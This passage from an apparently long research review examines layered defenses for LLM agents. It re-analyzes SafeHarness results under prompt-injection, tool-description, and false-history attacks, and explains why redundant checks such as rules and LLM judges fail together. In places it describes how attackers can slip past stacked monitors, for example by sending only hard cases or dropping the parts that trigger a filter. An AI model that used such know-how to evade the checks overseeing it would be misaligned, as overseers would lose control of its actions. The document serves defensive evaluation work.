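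Each agent ran once without an attack and once under each of five attacks. One attack put instructions in the task, one put instructions in a tool result, one altered the tool descriptions, and one inserted a false conversation history that gave permission for dangerous actions. The fifth combined the other four. The developers call the false history "memory injection", but it arrives in the same session, so it doesn't test what happens when an agent saves a memory in one session and recalls it in a later one.

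For comparison, the developers ran the agents with no defense, with a safety prompt, with an external filter on inputs and outputs, and with their reimplementation of LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system.

### Fewer successful attacks, at varying cost

SafeHarness cut attack success on the ReAct agent in chat mode from 49.2% to 26.4%. The relative reduction was about 42% averaged over all three agents and both modes. But the safety prompt alone lowered the ReAct rate to 38.7%, nearly half of the improvement, with very little engineering. The prompt also did better than the external filter (45.0%) and the reimplemented LlamaFirewall (44.8%). The developers had ranked the defenses by how deeply they are built into the agent, with the prompt as the shallowest, so depth alone doesn't explain the results.

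"Attack success" is also a misleading name. In the published tables, it matches the share of attacked tasks in which the agent did anything unsafe, whether or not the attacker had asked for it. If a user asks the agent to delete a system directory and the agent does so, that counts as a successful attack even if the agent ignored the attacker. The undefended ReAct agent acted unsafely in about 46.5% of tasks without any attack, and the attacks raised that rate by less than three percentage points on average.

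The table shows unsafe behavior in chat mode, as a share of the runs in which the agent gave a meaningful response. Each figure comes from at most 200 runs, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

| Condition | ReAct, no defense | ReAct, SafeHarness | Self-evolving, no defense | Self-evolving, SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% | 34.2% |
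| Instructions in the task | 47.0% | 22.0% | 52.5% | 20.3% |
| Instructions in a tool result | 44.6% | 26.4% | 54.4% | 35.4% |
| Altered tool descriptions | 54.4% | 29.9% | 58.3% | 32.1% |
| False conversation history | 56.6% | 37.9% | 71.8% | 56.0% |
| All four together | 56.9% | 24.2% | 83.1% | 57.0% |

False history and the combined attack remained the hardest for the self-evolving agent, which was still unsafe in more than half of its runs with every layer active. Oddly, with SafeHarness on, the ReAct agent behaved more safely under the combined attack than under no attack or under false history alone, even though the combined attack includes the false history.

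The feedback between layers probably explains much of this. An obvious attack triggers the filter, which makes the judge stricter about everything that follows, including a harmful request from the user. If so, shared warnings work as intended, but an attacker would do better to leave out the parts that trigger the filter.

For the ReAct agent, the share of tasks that received a meaningful response barely changed, from 95.3% to 94.3%. The multi-agent system's completion rate in chat mode fell more, from 86.5% to 77.9%, and from 81.5% to 69.5% when there was no attack. The developers attribute the decline to blocked unsafe actions, which is partly right. Without an attack, the share of tasks with an unsafe result fell by about 14 points, but the share with a safe result rose by only 2 or 3, because most of the difference became failures to respond. With the safety prompt instead, about 63%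 of the tasks ended safely, compared with about 47% under SafeHarness. Under attack, the prompt reduced unsafe behavior less than SafeHarness did, but this system still completed more tasks safely with the prompt (62.3% against 59.4%).

### Whether four layers are sufficient

The argument that the defense is sufficient shows only that every phase in the developers' own diagram has a layer, not that each layer catches what passes through it. The remaining unsafe behavior already shows that the defense is not sufficient in practice, and the design also has gaps in coverage.

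In the published execution loop, the checks on actions apply only when the model proposes a tool call. If the model writes a final answer instead, the loop returns it to the user unchecked, even if it contains a wrong fact, dangerous advice or a leaked secret. This matters for the benchmark too. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the benchmark's tasks involve harmful text without any unsafe tool call. The software may do more than the published loop, since *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeHarness as placing checks around final responses as well.

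The developers' threat table lists a separate protected memory, also outside the four layers, as the main defense against corrupted memory, with Correct as the backup. Loading has no layer of its own, and Constrain's signatures detect only changes made after registration.

The Correct layer also depends on Verify. In the published loop, a rollback happens only after Verify has diagnosed an injection, so nothing triggers one if Verify mistakes an attack for the user's intent. This limits Correct as a last resort, although the developers justify it by saying that all the other layers may fail.

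### One model as verifier and grader

GPT-4o-mini was both the judge inside Verify and the grader that decided whether each finished run was safe. If it fails to recognize a harmful action, the defense can let the action through and the grader can still mark the run as safe.

If the grader and the verifier miss the same unsafe acts, the defense looks better than it is. Suppose an undefended agent commits 100 unsafe acts, of which the grader overlooks 20. With the defense on, 30 of the acts get past the verifier, a true reduction of 70%. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the verifier's, the grader overlooks about 6 of those 30, and the measured count falls from 80 to 24, which is also 70%. The grader's errors roughly cancel out in this case because it misses about the same share of acts in both conditions. But if the verifier also misses all 20 acts that the grader overlooks, the measured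 count falls from 80 to 10, or 87.5%.

The overlap in SafeHarness is probably only partial, because the two roles receive different information. The grader gets the full record of the run and is told whether the task should be refused. The verifier's first prompt includes at most 500 characters of context, and its second at most 1,000. The developers acknowledge the risk of shared blind spots and say they cross-checked the grader with fixed rules. That check looks weak, because the paper prints three runs in which the grader rated the undefended agent's behavior fully unsafe, and the rules found a violation in only one of them.

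Two other groups have since tested SafeHarness with their own setups, which gives a better check. Qu and colleagues used 185 of the same 200 tasks and the same agent model, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Attack success fell from 34.6% to 17.1%, so the original result under attack doesn't seem to be an artifact of the grader. Without an attack, however, the rate of unsafe behavior barely changed, from 42.9% to 42.8%, whereas the original experiment found a large improvement. Shared blind spots could explain this discrepancy, but so could other differences between the setups.

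The new results also suggest where the protection comes from:

| Attack, as run by Qu and colleagues | Attack success, no defense → SafeHarness | Safely completed, no defense → SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the task | 28.3% → 23.2% | 35.7% → 38.0% |
| Instructions in a tool result | 27.1% → 23.8% | 46.5% → 47.9% |
| Altered tool descriptions | 38.1% → 4.9% | 29.6% → 14.1% |
| False conversation history | 47.5% → 29.8% | 35.2% → 40.8% |
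| All four together | 31.7% → 3.8% | 46.5% → 17.1% |

The two largest improvements were in the conditions with altered tool descriptions, which a signature check can detect without judging what the text means. These conditions also had the largest losses in completed work, presumably because blocking an agent's tools prevents most of its useful work along with most of the harm it could do. The defense improved results by about three points against instructions in tool results, the classic form of indirect prompt injection.

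Li and colleagues ran SafeHarness on three agent models and found that attack success fell from 17.2% to 10.5% on average, while safely completed tasks under attack fell from 61.6% to 44.8%. The original experiment had reported that the latter measure rose from 45.6% to 67.5% for the ReAct agent. Both later groups were promoting rival defenses and had little reason to tune SafeHarness carefully, but their agreement still casts doubt on the original claim that SafeHarness preserves useful work.

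None of these tests of SafeHarness used an adaptive attacker, and its developers call such attackers an open challenge. The attacks they used were not subtle, and one opens with a phrase that the paper gives as an example of what the filter looks for. Li and colleagues tested their own defense against an attacker who revised each attempt after seeing the agent's behavior and the grader's verdict. Attack success rose from 10.7% to 17.9% over 16 attempts. SafeHarness might do better or worse against such an attacker, but its figures for fixed attacks are best read as a lower limit on how often a determined attacker could succeed.

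### What happens when one layer is removed

Removing one layer at a time would help show whether each is necessary, but *SafeHarness* reports no such results in its main text or appendices. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found that its public code does contain a test for removing layers. They also found that the language model inside Inform could be hard to evaluate that way. By default, the model examines text only after a fixed pattern has matched, and the match alone is enough to flag the text. The model can rewrite the text, but it can't change whether later layers receive a warning. In a set of 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, the patterns matched 172 prompts. All 172 were attacks, which is 1.4% of the attacks in the set. Most of the prompts came from the researchers' own generator, so the share could be higher elsewhere.

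Their main experiment was on BARBICAN, a gateway that their own group built to screen text before an agent calls a tool. Its early stages send borderline prompts to a trained classifier. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured that classifier's contribution in several ways:

| Change | Decisions that changed, out of 25,000 |
|---|---|
| Switch it off and treat its prompts as allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
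| Switch it off and block its prompts unless another rule releases them | 135 |
| Switch it off and use the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Make it always answer "malicious" | 12 |
| Make it always answer "harmless" | 140 |
| Replace it with a much stronger classifier | 16 |
| Put that stronger classifier in an earlier stage instead | 1,015 |

Most of the effect in the first figure came from changing how the gateway treated the prompts, not from losing the classifier's judgment. A conventional removal test would probably have produced that figure, leading readers to credit the classifier with hundreds of detections. About 97% of the prompts that reached the classifier were attacks. Even if it labeled every prompt harmless, the gateway's rules would release only 152 of them, all attacks. A perfect classifier there could therefore do no better than one that labeled every prompt malicious.

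BARBICAN classifies prompts and doesn't run an agent, so its numbers don't apply to SafeHarness. The same difficulty arises, though, because SafeHarness also sends only some cases to the checks that require more computation. Before removing Verify, for example, an experimenter would have to decide whether the agent should then execute every call that Constrain permits or only those that the fixed rules approve. Adding layers in sequence, as *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) does, avoids that decision but makes each layer's apparent value depend on which layers were added before it.

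Qu and colleagues tested their own defense by replacing parts instead of removing them. It has a system prompt, a bank of rules, a safety memory and a tool policy, all of which they improved automatically over repeated trials. The improved version had an attack success rate of 5.5%. They then put back the original version of one part at a time:

| Part returned to its original version | Attack success |
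|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Rule bank | 6.4% |
| System prompt | 7.0% |
| Tool policy | 7.3% |
| Safety memory | 7.7% |
| All four | 8.6% |

The increases from undoing each of the four improvements separately add up to 6.4 points, about twice the 3.1 points lost by undoing all four together. This suggests that the improvements depend on one another more than they substitute for one another. If they were backups, undoing one would matter little, because the other three would make up for it. The evidence is thin, since one point is only about nine of the 925 attacked runs.

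Li and colleagues found an opposite case in an agent for telecom customer service. Their automated search dropped a general safety policy because it stopped no attack in the test that the more specific checks didn't already stop, though it might have stopped other attacks. Keeping the policy had reduced the agent's useful work by 10 points.

A single layer can also make a large difference when nothing else covers its threat. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) tested warning labels on text from memory. One agent refused an attack every time until its memory contained a record of a successful attack, after which 35% of attempts succeeded. Adding a label to the memory brought refusals back to 100%. The researchers chose this combination of agent, model and skill to make the effect of labels easy to see, so the average benefit is probably smaller.

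*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) added a human-approval layer to OpenClaw and tested it in 47 attack scenarios. OpenClaw alone stopped between 17% and 83% of the attacks, depending on the model, and the best combination of model and approval layer stopped 91.5%. But every configuration, with or without the layer, stopped fewer than a third of the attempts to escape the sandbox.

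## Why redundant checks can fail together

If an input filter and an LLM judge each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. In practice, the judge may miss more than 10% of the attacks that get past the filter.

### What correlation does to the joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. For two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, it is

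p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if they tend to fall on the same attacks, and negative if each check tends to catch what the other misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) explains that the formula is exact for any two checks that examine the same input, however they work.

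In the example, the square root is 0.09. If ρ is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%. That is more than four times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. The second check is still useful because it stops 54 of every 100 attacks that get past the first, though an independent check would stop 90.

The multiplication is most misleading when the checks are good:

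| Miss rate of each check | Joint miss rate if independent | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.41% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.040% |

If two checks each miss one attack in a thousand, even a correlation of 0.1 between their misses makes them about a hundred times as likely to both miss an attack as they would be if their misses were independent.

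Correlation can also make a weaker check the better addition. Suppose a designer already has a judge that misses 10% of attacks. Adding an equally good judge whose misses correlate with the first's at ρ = 0.4 brings the joint miss rate to 4.6%, while adding a set of fixed rules that independently misses 30% brings it to 3%. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) similarly point out in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that the two best intrusion detectors are not necessarily the best pair.

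ρ is easy to misread when the miss rates differ, because it can reach 1 only if they are equal. If fixed rules miss half of all attacks and a judge misses 10%, ρ cannot exceed 0.33. At that value, every attack that the judge misses also gets past the rules, so the rules add no protection. The formula also does not directly apply if one layer changes the next layer's input, as SafeHarness's input filter does when it rewrites suspicious text.

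### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence is N-version programming, which is much older than language models. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap code from language models has revived experiments with many versions. The method's reliability depends on the separately written programs failing on different inputs.

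Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

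The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, as calculated from Knight and Leveson's test statistic. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

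Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the students in the experiment used methods that were too casual and that the testing was inadequate. They also cited a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can also make programs fail together. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had tested for it with 20 other programs and had also rejected it. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, although they accepted that their result might not extend to other kinds of program. All the experiments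 in the dispute used student programmers and small programs.

Redundancy still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a majority vote among three. If the failures had been independent, the average would have fallen to about 0.000001. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

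### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs could fail together even if their programmers worked in complete isolation. Some inputs are simply harder than others. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random then both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

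joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product, which would be the joint rate if the checks failed independently. The variance can't be negative, so the joint rate is never lower than the product, and it equals the product only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's checks. Take two checks that share no code, model or data. Suppose that 80% of attacks are easy to spot and each check misses 0.5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each check misses 48%. Overall, each check misses 10%. Within each group the misses are independent, yet the joint miss rate is

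0.8 × 0.005² + 0.2 × 0.48² ≈ 0.046.

This is the same 4.6% as in the earlier example, so a correlation of 0.4 doesn't show that two checks share a flaw.

Small differences in difficulty between inputs only slightly raise the chance that redundant checks fail together. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The increase is much larger when nearly all failures fall on a few inputs. In one distribution that Eckhardt and Lee considered plausible, about 99% of inputs caused no failures. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but under this distribution it took seventeen programs to reach that rate.

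They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote worse. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a vote among more of them is more likely to be wrong. The same could happen to a system that polls several LLM judges and follows the majority. A system that blocks an action whenever any check flags it avoids this problem, but each added check produces its own false alarms.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two replaces the variance. Covariance can be negative, so a pair can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. For example, suppose half of all attacks use dangerous commands and half use misleading prose. Fixed rules miss 2% of the commands and 18% of the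 prose, and a judge does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.36%, compared with 1% under independence. Littlewood and Strigini say that an experiment with methods for finding software faults did produce better results than independence would predict.

### Common causes, including the attacker

Builders of redundant hardware also face common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The standard measure is the beta factor, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* defines as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other components too. If each component fails once in 1,000 uses and the beta factor is 10%, both components in a pair fail together about once in 10,000 uses, compared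 with once in a million if their failures were independent. For two equally reliable components that rarely fail, the beta factor nearly equals ρ.

In security, Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the adversary as the common cause. An attacker can make both checks fail by choosing the right inputs, without breaking anything the checks share. In the example with easy and hard attacks, an attacker who sends only hard ones raises the joint miss rate from 4.6% to 23%, although neither check has changed. The misses within the hard group are still independent, so ρ would be zero. Many attacks can therefore get through even when the correlation measured on an attacker's chosen inputs is low.

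Littlewood and Strigini argue that the value of redundancy in security depends on the attack, in response to the common objection that anyone who can defeat one defense can defeat two copies of it. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites. If each server has its own strong password, breaking into all of them takes about 13 times the work of breaking into one. If they all run software with the same defect, the extra servers add almost no work for the attacker. If corrupting one server is enough to subvert the whole set, extra servers give the attacker more places to start.

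EchoLeak was closer to the case of separate passwords, because the researchers needed a different way past each of Copilot's controls. Two judges built on the same model would be closer to a shared defect. In both cases, an attacker who finds a message that works can keep sending it until someone fixes the vulnerability.

Some security specialists object to using probabilities because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender still doesn't know which attack will come next. Estimating the probabilities is harder than justifying their use. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers need about 4,600 realistic trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. An attacker can make those trials unrealistic by changing tactics. Multiplying the checks' separate miss rates instead assumes that the checks fail independently,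 which the trials would have to establish. For much lower failure rates, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can neither measure the rate nor justify assuming independence.

### How an agent's layers come to share a cause

The table lists six ways an agent's layers can fail together. The examples for model family and training data are hypothetical, and the others draw on designs and incidents from earlier sections.

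| What the layers share | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | A filter and a judge built on the same model accept the same persuasive wording | A judge from another developer, or a fixed rule |
| Training data | Two filters trained on the same English-language attacks miss an attack in another language | Different training data, and tests on unfamiliar kinds of attack |
| Text they read | Yue's agent and a judge would both have worked from a conversation that had lost her instruction to wait | A complete log of the user's messages for the judge |
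| Runtime hook | AgentWard's memory and execution checks start from the same hook, so neither runs if it fails | A control outside the agent's software, such as a network restriction |
| Trusted label | Claude for Chrome and a judge would both treat a forged click as the user's request | Separate confirmation that the user made the request |
| Hard cases | An input filter and a memory check would both pass the note about the side door, because it contains nothing false or hostile | More information, or a limit on the action itself |

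Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the layers are also connected through the model they protect. Several of the defenses they studied read that model's internal activity or alter how it generates text. An input that pushes the model away from its usual safe behavior could therefore disturb several defenses at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as a hypothesis to test, since hard cases could also make several defenses fail together.

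### Shared flaws and shared hard cases

Programs can fail on the same cases without sharing a mistake, and Knight and Leveson's programs also included a shared mistake that rarely caused joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in close cases because of rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Many of the faults that did cause joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. A reviewer looking for common mistakes would have worried about the cosines and missed more serious overlaps.

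A shared flaw can be remedied by giving one of the checks a different model, another source of text or an independent hook. Separating the checks this way helps much less when some attacks are hard for both to catch. In the example with easy and hard attacks, the two checks already share nothing. Replacing one with another company's product would leave the joint miss rate at 4.6% if the new product missed the hard attacks just as often.

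Littlewood and Strigini call the alternative "tailored diversity", which means choosing each layer to be strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Suppose the replacement misses 7.5% of the easy attacks, far more than before, but only 20% of the hard ones. It still misses 10% overall, so it would score the same as the product it replaced if each were tested alone. But the joint miss rate falls to about 2%.

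For agents, a case is often hard because the check lacks information. A weaker model with access to the building manager's email might have noticed that the note omitted the words "this week", which even a better model couldn't have recovered from the note alone. If the information isn't available to any check, the designer can still restrict the action, for instance by requiring approval for every deletion.

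To find out which problem a pair of checks has, testers can sort attacks by type and measure how much the misses overlap within each type, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend for intrusion detectors. If the misses are independent within every type, differences in difficulty between types explain the correlation. If the misses are still correlated, the checks may share a flaw, or the types may be too broad and mix easy attacks with hard ones. These two explanations are hard to separate; *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* could not do so for LLM judges, nor could Alotaibi and Ahmed for filters. Testers can check more directly by changing one suspected cause at a time, for instance by giving one judge a different model but the same instructions and text. If the new judge misses as many attacks as the old one but fewer attacks get past both judges, the shared model was probably part of the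 problem.

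## Measured overlap between checks on the same agent action

Fixed rules and LLM judges work very differently, so a designer might expect them to miss different attacks. Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026) tested this on 1,119 actions an agent might propose, such as running a command or querying a database.

Five checks evaluated each action. One was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each check received only the proposed action, without the user's request or the conversation, and could allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. According to the labels, 560 of the actions should have been blocked.

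Yang had a stake in the rules. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, introduced them in May as part of a system that intercepts agents' actions, and the same project produced all three collections of test actions:

- The project used the first collection, of 300 actions, to tune the rules.
- Its team wrote the second, of 630 actions, after an early release of the rules. When an action exposed a missing rule, they added the rule and kept the action in the test.
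- A language model helped write the third, of 189 actions, which mostly involve cloud services that the rules weren't designed for. A human annotator outside the project labeled these actions without knowing the original labels, and the project discarded any on which the two disagreed.

The rules therefore had an advantage on the first two collections, which contain 473 of the 560 dangerous actions.

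### Rules with a judge, and two judges

The table compares two pairs of checks. For now, sending an action to a human counts as catching it.

| Pair | Miss rate of each check | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. The rules caught 52 of them and Haiku caught only 30, even though Haiku was more accurate than the rules overall. The correlation between Opus's and Haiku's misses is about 0.43, close to the 0.4 in the earlier hypothetical example.

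Yang's second *AgentTrust* report (June 2026) explains one half of the difference. Some dangerous actions are recognizable from the command itself, such as one that erases an entire disk. Others look just like harmless ones. For example, a command that sends data to a thief can differ only in its destination from one that sends data to a company's monitoring service. A rule that blocked every such command would also block the legitimate ones, so these cases need a judge.

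The reason judges miss things that rules catch is less obvious, but *Claw-Eval* (2026), a set of tests for agents, gives some evidence. A grader using fixed rules found 27 safety violations by matching the details of the agents' tool calls. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, missed 12 of them even though it had the full transcript and the grader's source code. Its responses sometimes excused the agent's actions. It missed the same 12 when it was also given the server's logs. Because the comparison included only violations that the rules had found, it couldn't reveal any that the rules missed.

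### Counting equivalent layers

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the checks' own miss rates. This is the number of independent layers, each with a miss rate of g, that would produce the measured joint miss rate. Two checks whose misses are independent score exactly 2.

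For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, so

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.1.

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, so

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3.

Across all four judges, the rules and one judge were worth 1.80 to 2.13 layers, while two judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57.

The measure has a floor, which is the score a pair would get if its misses overlapped as much as possible. Two checks can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, so the floor is

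ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g).

The floor is 1 when both checks have the same miss rate, and it rises as the rates move apart. Yang also tested a simple blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. If such a list caught nothing that a judge with a 10% miss rate had missed, it would add no protection, but the pair would still score 1.87. A score near 2 is therefore meaningful only if the floor is well below it. The floor is 1.06 for the rules and Opus and 1.00 for Haiku and Opus, so the contrast between those two pairs isn't an artifact of the formula.

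### Judges from different vendors

Using judges from different companies helped little here. GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model was equivalent to 1.40 to 1.57 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for two Claude models. Much of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 often sent actions to a human. If those actions count as misses, the ranges become 1.34 to 1.44 for the mixed pairs and 1.22 to 1.32 for the Claude pairs.

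Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek on the second and third collections. With escalations counted as misses, its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as two Claude models paired with each other. Its pair with the rules scored 1.83.

Combining DeepSeek with the rules would also produce more false alarms than using either alone. Each flagged 17 of the 246 harmless actions in those collections, and both flagged six of the same actions. A system that stopped every action flagged by either check would have stopped 28 harmless actions, or 11%.

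Other studies have also found correlated errors across vendors, though on tasks other than blocking an agent's actions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes tests in which language models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on one benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. In a larger group of six frontier judges, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

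The frontier judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Mixing the two groups therefore made the judges' errors less alike, but didn't reliably improve the panel's decisions. A majority vote of eleven mixed judges was right 91.5% of the time on this benchmark, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. On safety questions, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

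Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39. Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that would carry as much statistical information as *k* correlated ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

This number measures how much averaging the votes helps, not how often every check misses, so it isn't comparable with Yang's equivalent layers. But all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

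More accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even after accounting for whether they shared a developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

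Even a different type of judge may repeat the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how ordinary language models and cheaper, specialized models grade work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's high-confidence errors.

Errors in the labels could make these correlations look larger than they are. Suppose that judges are right 95% of the time and make mistakes independently, but 3% of the labels are wrong. Most of the judges will disagree with each wrong label and so appear to have made the same mistake. The judges would seem about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33 instead of 0.

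This may matter for the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. At least five of the six disagreed with the label on the same 14 of 400 pairs, or 3.5%. Reversing up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the correlation among the open models in the same study, but those models were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels would affect them less. The effect can be large. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared answers from six labs' models to 41 questions, and a provisional regrading cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.21.

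Labeling errors are unlikely to explain all of the overlap. The correlation in the regraded answers was still positive, and Kohli used labels based on 100 human annotators per item.

### Why a more accurate check can add nothing

A check's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three judges missed in each of the four possible groups of three, treating escalations as misses. The four counts add up to 98, with some actions counted more than once. The table shows how many of the 98 each additional check would catch.

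| Check added to three judges | Miss rate when tested alone | Caught, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rules plus extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| The 50-pattern blocklist | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the remaining judge have similar miss rates, but the rules catch nearly four times as many of the actions that the other judges missed.

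The extra cloud rules reduced the rules' own misses by 20%, which would have looked like a clear improvement in a product's test results, but they caught no additional actions that three judges had let through. In the cloud collection, all four judges had already caught every dangerous action that the new rules caught. Yang's distinction between recognizable and ambiguous threats helps explain this. The new rules caught more actions with recognizable signs of danger but made no progress in the categories where harmless and dangerous actions look alike.

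The extra rules also made the rule set look less independent of the judges. In the cloud collection, the score for the rules and Opus fell from 2.05 to 1.88 equivalent layers, although the pair missed the same number of actions as before. The extra rules caught only actions that Opus already caught, so Opus shared a larger share of the misses that remained. A designer who tried to maximize the number of equivalent layers might therefore reject a harmless improvement. However, this was only one set of extra rules, and a different set might well catch something new.

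A check can also be useful without making the group's errors more independent. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven LLM judges vote on whether programs were correct, then replaced one judge with the result of running some of each program's tests. On the main benchmarks, the tests' errors correlated at 0.31 with the judges' errors, slightly higher than the 0.28 between judges, and the effective number of votes didn't measurably change. Yet average accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The whole gain came from 4–3 votes, the only ones that a single replacement can change.

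On a harder benchmark, the correlation between tests and judges was close to zero. A deterministic check is therefore not automatically independent of LLM judges. The tests had a built-in advantage because they came from the same test suite that determined whether a program was correct. They were also more accurate alone (87.6%) than in the best combination with the judges that Shu tried (85.6%). A security system that blocks an action whenever any layer flags it does not decide by majority vote, so its designers would need to measure directly what each layer adds.

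### Sending an action to a human

Some of Yang's results depend on whether sending an action to a human counts as catching it. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than the rules (3) or the Claude models (2 to 17). Yang reports that the choice reversed five conclusions:

| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
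| Correlation of its misses with those of the Claude models | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dangerous actions it catches that all three Claude models missed | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude model | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Some of these results don't fully reverse under the stricter count. GPT-5.5 still has the lowest miss rate of the four judges, for instance, though Opus is close behind at 10.9%. But every change goes in the same direction. Counting escalations as catches makes GPT-5.5 look better and more independent because it gets credit for decisions it leaves to someone else.

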